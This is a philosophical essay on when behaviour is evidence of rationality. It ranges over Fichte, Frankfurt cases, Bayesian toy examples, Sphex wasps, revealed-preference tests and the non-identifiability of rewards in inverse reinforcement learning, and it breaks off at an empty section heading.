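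Fichte argues that anyone with a human face must recognise and respect the human shape in others, taking in its features at a glance. He points to their upright posture, eyes that can picture a statue before the chisel touches the marble, and mouths that nature made for eating but that come to express feeling. He concludes that the "human form is necessarily sacred to man." He thinks that hardly anyone, on first seeing another human being, would run away as if from a wild animal or prepare to eat him, though plenty of people have fled from strangers or attacked them on sight. In his view, people instead expect to communicate, and they do so by nature and reason, not habit.

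If the human shape worked as a trigger, a summons would be poor evidence of reason. A greylag goose that sees an egg outside her nest rolls it back in, and she will do the same with a ball. Someone who responded to the human shape the way the goose responds to an egg would also talk to mannequins. If you saw this person talk to a baby, you could conclude that the baby was the right shape, but not that the person had any concept of its freedom.

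Fichte tries to explain how one person can affect another without causing the response. He claims that to hear what you say, I must silently reproduce your words with the organ I would use to speak them, and that to see an object, I must inwardly trace its outline. He thinks people sometimes ask you to repeat something they heard perfectly well because they had not yet repeated it to themselves. He assigns this inner imitation to a "higher organ", separate from the "lower organ" that moves the body, and posits a subtle kind of matter that affects only the higher one. I can stop imitating whenever I like. As Ikäheimo reads him, the adult therefore gives himself the impulse to summon the infant, by freely imitating an effect the infant might have had on him, rather than being caused to do so by the infant.

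Ikäheimo finds this solution unstable. If nothing outside the adult causes him to imitate the infant's influence, he may or may not have a motive to do so, so the infant's rationality again depends on chance.

Fichte also describes the compulsion as a matter of consistency, since an adult who sees that an infant is potentially rational would contradict himself by not treating it accordingly. Ikäheimo replies that this confuses classifying the infant as potentially rational with acting on that classification. An adult who believes that a baby could become rational and never speaks to it has failed the baby badly, but it is hard to say how he has contradicted himself.

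Fichte's premises cannot all be true, and the easiest one to give up is that my rationality must not depend on chance. A child whose parents might never have spoken to her is no less rational for that, just as a child whose parents met by accident is no less alive. Fichte himself goes on to say that when two people see each other, each must inwardly recognise the other, with "not the smallest play-room for freedom", but each is still free to choose whether to treat the other's body as mere matter. Fichte infers someone's rationality from how they treat me, so compulsory inward recognition does not undermine the inference.

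### When reasons leave only one option

Fichte says that consistency compels the summoner "as a rational being". This necessity differs from the kind that a locked gate imposes. An action is rationally necessary if it is the only one that the agent's reasons permit.

When reason requires an action, Kant's holy will cannot do otherwise, but it would act differently if its reasons required something else. Suppose a friend leaves money with a holy will and then asks for it back. Given those reasons, the holy will must return the money. But if it learned that the friend meant to hire a poisoner, it would keep the money. A locked gate, by contrast, keeps a stranger out whatever reasons she has for going in.

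Martin Luther may have been a rational agent who could not have acted otherwise. In 1521, an imperial assembly at Worms asked him to take back what he had written against the Church. He refused and, according to tradition, said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." In *Elbow Room* (1984), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that Luther may have been right about this, but was not trying to escape responsibility for his refusal. Dennett says that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars. He attributes this to seeing clearly what is wrong with it, not to a lack of ability.

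Luther's refusal to recant shows reason, while a stranger who halts before a hosepipe on a lawn because of a pathological dread of snakes does not, but neither of two senses of "could" distinguishes the cases. A sceptic may say that Luther could have recanted, since he would have done so if he had tried. In that sense, the stranger could also have crossed the lawn. In the agent-level sense, neither of them had an alternative, because given Luther's beliefs and aims, only a refusal could follow.

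Luther and the stranger differ in how they would respond to other reasons. Luther told the assembly that he would give way if someone convinced him from Scripture or by plain reason. The stranger would not cross the lawn even to pull a child out of the pond. Luther is responsive to reasons, meaning that he is disposed to act differently when the reasons are different, and the stranger on that lawn is not.

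Luther's refusal was also good evidence of his convictions. A man with those convictions was almost certain to refuse. Suppose that one in twenty men without them would have refused when facing outlawry and perhaps burning at the stake (the figure is invented). The refusal then multiplies the odds that Luther had those convictions by nearly twenty, even though they left him no alternative. So the counterfactual condition is too strict if it requires that an agent with exactly the same reasons might have acted differently. It should require only that the agent would have acted differently without those reasons. An onlooker at Worms would still have to consider whether Luther was merely stubborn, and would want to know if he had ever given up an opinion because of an argument.

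### Wolf's asymmetry

Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, argues that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can be responsible for it even if she could not have done anything else, whereas someone who does wrong is responsible only if he could have acted otherwise.

In *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) recount an example from Wolf's later book. A woman sees a boy drowning and jumps in to save him without stopping to think. Because she understands the situation so well and her moral commitment is so strong, she could not have stayed on the beach. Wolf thinks she still deserves praise. But if kleptomania or a terrible childhood leaves someone unable to do right, Wolf thinks he does not deserve blame. The freedom that matters to Wolf is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. According to *Freedom and Reason*, she asks why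 anyone would want to be able to act for other reasons.

Wolf's asymmetry concerns praise and blame, so it does not apply to evidence that someone is rational. A man whose upbringing left him unable to see anything wrong with fraud may still plan one brilliantly, which is evidence that he can reason. But the rescuer, like Luther, acts for a reason without being able to act otherwise.

Her jumping in is not decisive evidence of rationality by itself, since a Newfoundland dog might do the same and be just as unable to hold back. An observer could learn more from a day when the boy was only diving for coins, or when a lifeguard had already reached him. On such a day the woman would stay where she was, but the dog might well drag the boy out anyway.

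### Whether a rational agent must be able to go wrong

Some philosophers doubt that a holy will, which never goes wrong, could be following norms at all. Christine Korsgaard argues that a norm binds only a being that can violate it. Her main example is the principle that one should take the means to one's ends. Suppose I say I want to catch the early train, and then I stay in bed. Someone might tell me that I can't really have wanted to catch it. If he said this every time, nothing I did could count as failing to take the means to my ends, and the principle would describe whatever I did instead of guiding me.

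Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, objects to extending this thought to every agent. A norm must rule something out, so some possible agent must be able to break it, but it doesn't follow that every agent subject to it must be able to. The stronger claim would exclude a perfectly rational agent from rationality because it always acted correctly. Lavin grants that each kind of practical thought has its own characteristic way of going wrong, but he considers it a further claim that everyone who has such thoughts must be liable to go wrong in that way.

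The train example supports only the weaker claim. The principle, as the critic uses it, is problematic because nobody could fail to follow it, whereas a holy will follows norms that other people break every day.

An observer needs only the weaker claim, that an agent who wasn't rational could have acted otherwise in the same position. Suppose a beginner plays chess on a website that rejects illegal moves. Her bishops always move diagonally, but that isn't evidence that she knows the rule, because the website would block any other move even if she didn't. A grandmaster playing on a wooden board may be incapable of moving a bishop illegally in a serious game. Her moves are still evidence that she knows the rule, because someone who didn't know it could have moved the bishop anywhere.

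A being that cannot ignore a reason might also act wrongly because it is misinformed. If a holy will were not all-knowing, it might give the friend's money to a convincing impostor. That mistake would be further evidence of its reasons, since it would give the impostor the money only while it believed he was the friend.

### Frankfurt's standby controller

In all these examples, the agent's own reasons leave no alternative. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, describes a man who has no alternative because of something unrelated to his reasons. Frankfurt argues against the principle that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided.

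Frankfurt first imagines a man called Jones who has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones might be so stubborn that the threat makes no difference to him, or he might panic, forget his decision and act out of fear alone. Frankfurt is most interested in a Jones who would have given in to the threat but in fact acts only on his earlier decision. He thinks this Jones is fully responsible.

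One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore introduces Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make him decide on that action, by a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Black can tell in time because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. In fact, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

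Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt thinks Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had been absent. Jones also weighed his reasons and acted on them, and Black's presence had no influence on how he did so.

The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describe a common reply called the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some early sign of what Jones is going to decide. According to the reply, Jones controls whether he gives that sign, so he still has a slight alternative. But if the sign is a twitch, Jones doesn't give it for a reason, and it is hard to see how being able to twitch could make his decision any more his own.

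David Widerker and Robert Kane make the point about the sign harder to answer. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, his decision was already determined, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones may still decide the other way after Black has chosen not to interfere, so he has an alternative.

*Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) answers with an example that needs no sign of what the agent will decide. Black starts a hidden process in a man's brain that will make him decide, at a set time, to steal a car, unless he makes that decision on his own at that very moment. The process doesn't monitor him or depend on what he is inclined to do. At the set time, he decides on his own to steal the car, which pre-empts the process. The coincidence is far-fetched, but a counterexample only has to be possible.

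*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that freedom is compatible with determinism, but holds that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of someone who believes that responsibility requires an alternative. One can resist these stories by saying that Jones keeps his ability to decide otherwise, just as a glass packed in styrofoam stays fragile. This may save the principle about responsibility, but it does not help an observer, for whom the opportunity to act otherwise matters as much as the general ability.

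Fischer and Ravizza use a Frankfurt case against Wolf. Joe plans to push a child off a pier. His accomplice Max worries that Joe might waver, so he secretly installs a device in Joe's brain that would force him to go through with it. Joe pushes the child without hesitating, and the device only monitors him. Joe is to blame although he had no alternative, so responsibility for a bad action does not require an alternative any more than responsibility for a good one does. Fischer and Ravizza allow that a weaker asymmetry might survive for agents like the rescuer, where the thing that makes the action inevitable also produces it.

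### From the agent to the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish the actual sequence, the events that led Joe to push the child, from the alternative sequence, what would have happened if he had wavered. Max's device would control Joe only in the alternative sequence. In their 1998 book, they build a theory of responsibility on this distinction. They ask whether the mechanism that produced the act would have responded to different reasons, regardless of what the agent could have done.

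To apply their test to Joe, we identify the mechanism that actually operated, his ordinary deliberation, and imagine it at work where he has a strong reason not to push the child, such as a policeman standing on the pier. We leave out Max's device because it is a different mechanism. If Joe, deliberating in his ordinary way, would take the policeman into account and, in at least some such situation, hold back, then his deliberation is responsive to reasons. He can then be responsible for the push even though, with the device in place, he himself could not have held back.

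They illustrate this with a driving-school car that has two sets of controls. The learner turns right, but if she had tried to go left, the instructor would have turned the car right. The learner steers the car even though she couldn't have made it go anywhere else.

The test would be too easy to pass if responding to any reason at all were enough. A man who would refrain from murder only if his victim wore a green hat is hardly weighing reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the mechanism recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. They set a weaker requirement for acting on those reasons, because weak-willed people often see what they should do but don't do it.

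Their theory depends on knowing what counts as the same mechanism, but they give no general rule for deciding this. If the mechanism were "deliberation with Max's device attached", it would produce the push whatever the reasons, and Joe would fail the test. It is natural to treat the device as separate here because it does nothing. It would be harder to decide whether a drug that slightly calmed Joe's nerves was part of the mechanism.

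The theory also doesn't commit them to saying that determinism is compatible with responsibility. Fischer's earlier article *Responsibility and Control* (1982) argues that someone can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require control over alternatives and still believe that determinism rules responsibility out.

### What an onlooker can infer

Joe's deliberation may be responsive to reasons, but someone watching from the beach sees only the push. Frankfurt himself remarks that when either a threat or Jones's own decision could have moved him to act, it will be very difficult to know which one did.

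Suppose a hundred strangers come to your open gate, each with an implant that will make her stop if she is about to go in. Sixty would stop out of courtesy. The other forty would take the short cut, but their implants stop them. You see all hundred stop. As at a locked gate, you learn nothing about whether a stranger is courteous by watching her stop, and the chance that she is stays at 60 per cent. If you don't know about the implants, you may conclude that she stopped out of courtesy. You may be right, but you would have concluded the same about any of the forty whose implants stopped them.

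Suppose a stranger has an implant that will stop her if she is about to go in, and a lamp lights up whenever the implant intervenes. She stops and the lamp stays dark. You can infer that she stopped of her own accord, although she could not have gone in. You infer this from the lamp, which would have lit up if she had been about to go in. Her stopping adds no further evidence, because she would have stopped in any case. The case is therefore not a counterexample to the condition on inference.

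The examples come out as follows, if "reasons" means the agent's reasons for doing what it did:

| Agent | Could act otherwise with the same reasons? | Would act otherwise with different reasons? | Is the act evidence of reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luther, Wolf's rescuer, a holy will | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stranger who dreads snakes | No | No | No |
| Stranger at a locked gate | No | No | No |
| Jones, with Black standing by | No | No | No, although he acts for a reason |

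If Luther and the rescuer really had no alternative, they are counterexamples to the claim that a rational being must be able to act otherwise with the reasons it has. A holy will is another, if one is possible. Luther would also be a counterexample to the claim that we can infer an agent's rationality from its actions only if it could have acted otherwise with the same reasons. None of the three is a counterexample to the condition on inference if "could have acted otherwise" means that the agent would have acted otherwise had its reasons been different.

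Jones's case shows that a person can act for a reason even when he would have done the same thing whatever his reasons were. Black might stand ready to intervene throughout Jones's life but never need to, because Jones always does what Black wants. Jones would then be rational all his life without ever having had an alternative. An onlooker who knew about Black could infer from Jones's sensible behavior that somebody had reasons for it, but could not infer that Jones himself had them.

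## How observed behaviour can show that another action was possible

An act that was certain to happen whether or not the agent was rational, such as stopping at a locked gate or Jones's decision with Black standing by, is not evidence of rationality. But an observer seldom knows beforehand whether the gate is locked or someone like Black is standing by, and often has to infer that from behaviour too.

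Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, distinguishes between the argument from analogy, which starts from one's own case, and an inference that any third person could draw from another's behaviour. The argument here requires only the third-person inference.

### One restraint and one crossing

Suppose there is a gap in the hedge at the bottom of your garden. Every evening at dusk, something comes along the lane to the gap, where it either cuts across your lawn or stops. It is too dark to see what it is, and you think three explanations are equally likely (all the figures are invented):

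- A considerate neighbour is on her way home. She crosses on 90% of evenings when the lawn is empty, but on only 5% when someone is sitting there.
- Someone has stretched wire netting across the gap, so nothing ever gets through.
- A robot mower has strayed from next door. It goes through the gap half the time, whether or not anyone is on the lawn.

On Monday you are sitting on the lawn, and whatever is in the lane stops at the gap. You update your opinion by multiplying the probability of each explanation by the probability of the stop under that explanation, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. On Tuesday you watch from the kitchen, the lawn is empty, and the visitor crosses. You update in the same way.

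| Explanation | At the start | Chance of Monday's stop | After Monday | Chance of Tuesday's crossing | After Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considerate neighbour | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Netting | 0.33 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Mower | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

After Monday, the netting is slightly more probable than the neighbour, because the netting made the stop certain, whereas the neighbour might have crossed. More evenings like Monday would widen the gap. After ten stops in a row with someone on the lawn, the probability of the mower is close to zero, that of the netting is 0.63 and that of the neighbour is 0.37. An obstacle becomes a more likely explanation the longer you see only restraint, always in the same circumstances.

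Tuesday's crossing rules out the netting. Walking over an empty lawn isn't especially considerate, and if you had seen only the crossing, you should have put the neighbour at 0.64. She reaches 0.77 because she held back on one evening and crossed on the other.

These figures assume equal odds at the start. If you remember putting up netting last week, your starting odds should be different. *Critical Notice*, a discussion of Sober's *Evidence and Evolution*, explains that it is often impossible to choose starting probabilities that aren't arbitrary. Likelihoodists therefore compare only how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. The two evenings together are 3.4 times as probable under the neighbour hypothesis as under the mower hypothesis, and anyone who accepts the percentages should agree on that ratio, whatever they believed on Sunday.

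### A gate with a sensor

You have also assumed that the gap was the same on both evenings. Tuesday's crossing shows that the visitor could cross on Tuesday. It is evidence that they could have crossed on Monday only if the gap was already open then. Someone could have taken the netting down in between.

A harder case is an obstacle that tends to be present when the reason is. Suppose a sensor shuts a gate across the gap on 95% of evenings when someone is on the lawn and, through a fault, on 10% of evenings when nobody is. Whatever is in the lane always goes through if the gate is open. The sensor gate then produces the same rates as the considerate neighbour. If you add it to the list and start with four equal probabilities, the neighbour and the sensor gate each end up at 0.44 after Tuesday, with the mower at 0.13. The neighbour and the sensor gate would still be equally probable after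 a year of observations.

If the sensor gate is the explanation, the visitor could have crossed on Tuesday but not on Monday. The contrast between the evenings then shows that something responds to people on the lawn, but not that anything understands a reason to leave them alone.

To tell the neighbour from the gate, you have to change her reasons without changing what the sensor detects. For example, you could sit on the lawn and beckon. If she then comes through 90% of the time, while the gate still shuts 95% of the time, a crossing multiplies the odds in her favour by 18. You could also leave her reasons alone and block her usual route by parking a wheelbarrow in the gap. Someone who wants to get home may squeeze past it or walk round by the road, whereas a mower may keep bumping into it. If the visitor changes its movements but keeps the same destination, that is evidence that it is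 trying to get there.

None of this is conclusive, because an engineer could fit a camera that recognises beckoning. You would then have to try something the engineer had not anticipated, such as calling out that the lawn is wet or that her cat is in your kitchen.

### Descartes's two tests

In the *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes used this thought to distinguish people from machines that look like them. One of his tests is speech. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* separates a simple version of this test, in which machines could never use words to declare their thoughts, from a more critical one, in which Descartes grants that a machine might produce words, and even suitable ones. It might ask what you wanted to say if you touched it in one place, and cry out in pain if you touched it in another. But he thought it could not arrange its words to answer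 whatever anyone said to it.

His other test is versatile action. Descartes argued that machines might do many things as well as we do or better, but would fail at others, and that these failures would show they did not act from knowledge. Reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while a machine's organs "need a particular arrangement for each particular action", in the translation quoted in *Descartes's Method for Certainty of Knowledge*. He thought it "morally impossible" (too improbable to take seriously) that any machine could have enough organs to act in all the circumstances of life as our reason enables us to.

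A machine with a separate part for each reply could give any particular reply, so one good answer does little to rule out such a machine. But the machine would need another part for each unforeseen question, so it would be very unlikely to answer a long run of them well.

Descartes was wrong to think that no machine could pass the speech test, since language models now answer questions for which nobody prepared a reply. His reasoning still works against the machine he had in mind, which would need a separate part for each question, because language models aren't built that way. Passing the test rules out a stock of ready-made responses, but it doesn't show what produced the answers instead. Failing it doesn't rule out reason, since a traveller who doesn't speak your language may be unable to answer your question.

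### The wasp and the cricket

The digger wasp *Sphex* provides the best-known example of behaviour that looks reasoned until someone changes the circumstances. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the version that philosophers repeat to a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it on the threshold, goes in as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in again. On one occasion this happened forty times. Dennett used the story repeatedly, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for mindless behaviour of this kind.

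The experiment removes the wasp's reason for inspecting the burrow and changes nothing else. A wasp that has just inspected the burrow has no need to do so again. If she does so anyway, her first inspection, however sensible it looked, was probably not a response to doubt about the burrow.

But many wasps don't behave like this. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also tried the experiment on another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three moves. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested one wasp on three days, and she gave up the visit after four, four and seven moves. Keijzer found that a 1931 book in Wooldridge's references reported both Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in a single paragraph, but Wooldridge retold only the forty repetitions.

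In 1985, Jane Brockmann published the most systematic study that Keijzer found. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the routine, five stopped looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

It is also unclear whether the visit is an inspection. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, pointed out that some of them use it to turn round, so that they come out head first and can seize the prey. Brockmann thought that going in again was a sensible precaution, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. A wasp that goes in to turn round has the same reason to do so the fortieth time as the first, and is no more mindless than someone who unlocks his front door every evening. An observer therefore has to know what a behaviour is for before treating its lack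 of change as a failure to respond to reasons.

A fading reflex would also lead wasps to break the routine, so the ones that broke it did not prove that they could reason. Teschner saw something more suggestive on a steep slope, where one wasp's caterpillar kept sliding away before the wasp could turn and grab it. After six failures, the wasp gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. She had found a new means to what looks like the same end. A single case is weak evidence, however, and she may have found the grip by accident.

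Around 1940, Gerard Baerends got better evidence by controlling what marked wasps found in their nests. Wasps of the species he studied keep several nests at once and visit each without prey before deciding how much to bring. He replaced natural nests with plaster ones so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted their deliveries to what they had found on the visit, so these visits were inspections, and the effect lasted into the next day. Like the contrast between Monday and Tuesday, this shows that the wasp responds to something relevant, but it leaves open whether she has any concept of what her larva needs.

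### Choices that could not have been inconsistent

Economists have a similar problem when they test whether shoppers are rational, meaning only that some fixed ranking of preferences, however eccentric, could have produced their purchases. If you buy one basket of goods when you could have afforded another, you reveal that you prefer the one you bought. The weak axiom of revealed preference says that you must not also reveal the opposite. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) explain in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that researchers mostly use a generalised axiom, which also follows chains of comparisons through several baskets. If the purchases satisfy this axiom, some utility function (a numerical ranking of baskets) would have generated them, but a single violation means that no such function exists.

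Suppose Ruth has £10 a day to spend on apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs £1 and a pear £2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped. She buys two apples and four pears on Monday, and four apples and two pears on Tuesday. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for £8, so her choices reveal that she preferred Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. No fixed ranking of the two baskets allows both preferences.

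Ruth failed the test because her budgets allowed her to make contradictory choices. To do so, she has to buy more than 3⅓ of the more expensive fruit on both days, out of a possible 5, since only then does each basket cost less at the other day's prices. The fruit can be cut up, so a shopper choosing at random could pick any point on the budget line. If every point is equally likely, this shopper has a one in three chance of buying that much on each day. If the two days' choices are also independent, the shopper has a one in nine chance of failing the test.

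Now suppose that prices stay the same and Ruth's income rises from £10 to £20, so the two budget lines are parallel. She could have afforded Monday's basket on Tuesday but not Tuesday's on Monday, so her choices can't contradict each other, whatever she buys. Passing this test is therefore no evidence that she is rational. Passing when the budget lines cross is weak evidence, because a rational shopper always passes and a random one passes eight times in nine. A pass then multiplies the odds that Ruth is rational by 9/8.

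Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, introduced the share of random shoppers that a test would catch as a measure of its power. He took the random shopper from the economist Gary Becker, who had used it in 1962 for a related purpose. *Tests of Competing Theories of Consumer Choice and the Representative Consumer Hypothesis* (1987) explains that people who aren't maximising anything may still buy less of a thing when its price rises, because the price changes what they can afford. A random shopper with Ruth's £10 buys an average of 2.5 pears when they cost £2 each and 5 when they cost £1. An observer might mistake this effect of the budget for thrift.

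Experimenters can design much more powerful tests. Andreoni and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which people divided money between themselves and a partner. In that experiment, 75% of random choosers would have violated the axiom, but only 9% of the actual participants did. In another experiment, on gambles with possible gains, 91% of random choosers would have violated it, and 44% of participants did. A larger share of participants passed the first test, but a pass on the second was stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds that a person was choosing consistently rather than at random by about 11, compared with 4 for the first.

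People don't shop at random, though, and a test's power depends on which other kind of chooser the researcher has in mind. Andreoni and colleagues describe two crossing budgets that would catch a uniformly random chooser about 12% of the time. They invent pairs of shoppers and shuffle each pair's choices. The shuffled choices violate the axiom 25% of the time for one pair but never for another, whose choices lie elsewhere on the same two budget lines. If people rarely choose near the point where the budgets cross, an experiment may have little chance of catching them, even if it would catch many random choosers.

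Data from ordinary life are often a weaker test of rationality, because incomes tend to rise while relative prices stay fairly stable, so the budget lines hardly cross. When such data pass, Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, say it is hard to know whether this is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that the conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes". Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare a shopper who passes on ten shopping trips to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam but may have guessed. They calculate how many trips would be enough to expose, with a given probability, a shopper who departs from rationality by a given amount. They don't have to assume a particular way in which irrational shoppers choose, but they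 do need a known limit on how sharply purchases can change when prices do, which they admit may be hard to determine in practice.

Passing even a powerful test of consistency doesn't show that an agent is reasoning. Andreoni and colleagues mention an experiment in which even very drunk people chose fairly consistently. A machine that spent half its money on apples and half on pears, whatever they cost, would never violate the axiom. Like the sensor gate, the machine responds to its circumstances in an orderly way, and a utility function describes what it does. An observer would need evidence beyond its purchases to tell whether it has any use for the fruit.

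### What a record leaves open

Every test so far samples a few situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even many observations, together with the assumption that the agent is rational, may not determine what it would do in other situations. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each one affects patients. An observer knows all this, as well as what the system is trying to maximise and that it always picks what it believes is best. In the original patients, treatment B does well 60% of the time and treatment A 40%, so the system picks B. Doctors then want to use the system for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug.

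The observer cannot tell which treatment the system will pick for these patients. Two models of the disease fit everything observed equally well. In one, B now succeeds 80% of the time and A 20%. In the other, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40%. The record shows how blood pressure and recovery were related, but not how recovery would go if something else fixed the blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice in the new setting, especially if the new condition was already common in the old one. Otherwise, the observer may have to put the agent in the new setting to learn what it would do.

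Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) make the opposite assumptions in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their observer knows what an agent would do in every possible situation but cannot assume that the agent is rational. The question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program is meant to infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

An agent can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a score to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete list of what the agent does in each situation, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. A planner and reward function fit the observed behaviour if p(R) = π.

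The trouble is that many pairs fit. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which does with a reward function whatever p would do with its reverse. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose that going round by the road always scores 0 for your neighbour. If she is considerate and wants the short cut, crossing the lawn scores −1 when someone is on it and +1 when it is empty, and she picks the action with the higher score. Now suppose instead that she loves to disturb people and hates short cuts, so the scores are reversed, but she always picks the action with the *lower* score. She still goes round when you are on the lawn and crosses when you aren't. Beckoning to her doesn't help, because she would respond the same way in both cases. The record already covers what she would do in every situation, and both descriptions fit all of it.

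When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. So are some stranger pairs, such as an agent that wants nothing and has a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward. They also conjecture that the description most people would accept is considerably more complex, because it must specify which of a person's habits are biases and how strong each one is. The argument from reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, which is less secure because a complicated description could still belong to the shortest program that generates the behaviour. The laws of physics, for example, may be complicated and still be the simplest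 account of what happens.

The mistake could be serious for anyone who wants to help. If a helper knows nothing about an agent's rationality, then whatever the helper does, some reward function fits the record and makes the loss at least half the largest possible. Someone who only wants to predict the neighbour can ignore the problem, because both descriptions predict the same thing. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes between ascribing beliefs and aims to a thing in order to predict it, as Dennett does, and ascribing preferences to it in order to satisfy them.

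The result does less damage to an inference about reason than to one about aims. The reversed neighbour has to work out what would serve her in order to do the opposite. The planner −p is by definition the planner p with its sign changed, so it contains all of p's reasoning. If she goes round by the road when you are on the lawn and comes through when you beckon, both descriptions imply that she grasps the difference, though they differ on whether she is kind. The agent that wants nothing is harder to dismiss, since its planner ignores its reward. But that planner still has to produce a suitable action in every situation, including those Descartes thought no stock of special parts could cover, and reasoning may be the shortest way to do that.

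### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that people can know what others want. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The obvious one is that people are usually better at getting what they want than at avoiding it, which excludes the reversed neighbour.

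A fixed assumption about how people plan also makes further observation useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, under such an assumption, combining observations from several environments can reduce uncertainty about an agent's reward. Without the assumption, observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the reversed neighbour can be reversed in all of them.

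But assuming perfect rationality can lead to wrong conclusions about what an agent wants. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that assumed she planned perfectly might infer that she enjoys losing sleep over deadlines she then misses. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to get a program to learn how an agent plans. In one version, the program was first given examples of the agent's behaviour in tasks where the agent's aims were known. In another, it initially assumed that the agent was close to optimal.

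The experiments used simulated agents with built-in biases, which moved around a grid towards good locations and away from bad ones. Learning how an agent planned could give better estimates of its aims than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network that did the learning could only plan approximately, and its errors outweighed the benefit. So the assumptions remove the impossibility in principle, but in these experiments a model that planned exactly but was slightly wrong about the agent did better than a flexible, learned one.

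Another way to narrow the choice is to examine the agent's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and his confident play suggests that he might. She calls, which fits two aims that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his manner that he holds the better hand.

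If Alice were a program, you could read her code. One version might estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above a half, while another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both versions might call on the same hand, but the code would show which one was trying to win, provided that a variable labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one. A human Alice has no such labels, so you would first have to find out what her brain activity represents. You could also wait for a hand in which she knows Bob's cards and see whether she still tries to win. Most people would do this, and it works as long as you assume that Alice will usually try to get what she wants once she knows how.

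## Experiments on telling unwilling from unable

Psychologists have tested whether infants, adults and animals distinguish someone who won't do something from someone who can't. In the most common experiment, a person repeatedly hands over food or toys and then sometimes fails to. She may tease the subject with an item she could hand over, or she may be unable to hand it over because she drops it or something blocks her way. Subjects get nothing in either case, so if they react differently, they must be reacting to something other than the outcome.

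Tanya Behne and colleagues (2005) tested whether infants distinguish an unwilling adult from an unable one. In some trials the experimenter was unwilling to hand over a toy, and teased the infant with it or played with it herself. In others she tried to pass it over but dropped it. Infants of nine months and older were more impatient with the unwilling experimenter, reaching for the toy and looking away from her more often. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

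*The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (2026), a paper on free will in living and artificial systems, interprets this as infants inferring a hidden refusal behind identical physical outcomes. But the events leading to those outcomes looked different. A teasing hand jerks back, whereas a dropped toy rolls away, and an infant might find the first more annoying without having any idea of refusal. There is better evidence that infants can recognize what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* used the fact that infants get bored with a repeated event and look longer at one that seems new. It found that 10- and 12-month-olds treated a failed reach, like a successful one, as aimed at a goal. To distinguish refusal from inability, an infant must also understand what stopped the person from succeeding.

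### At the feeding hole

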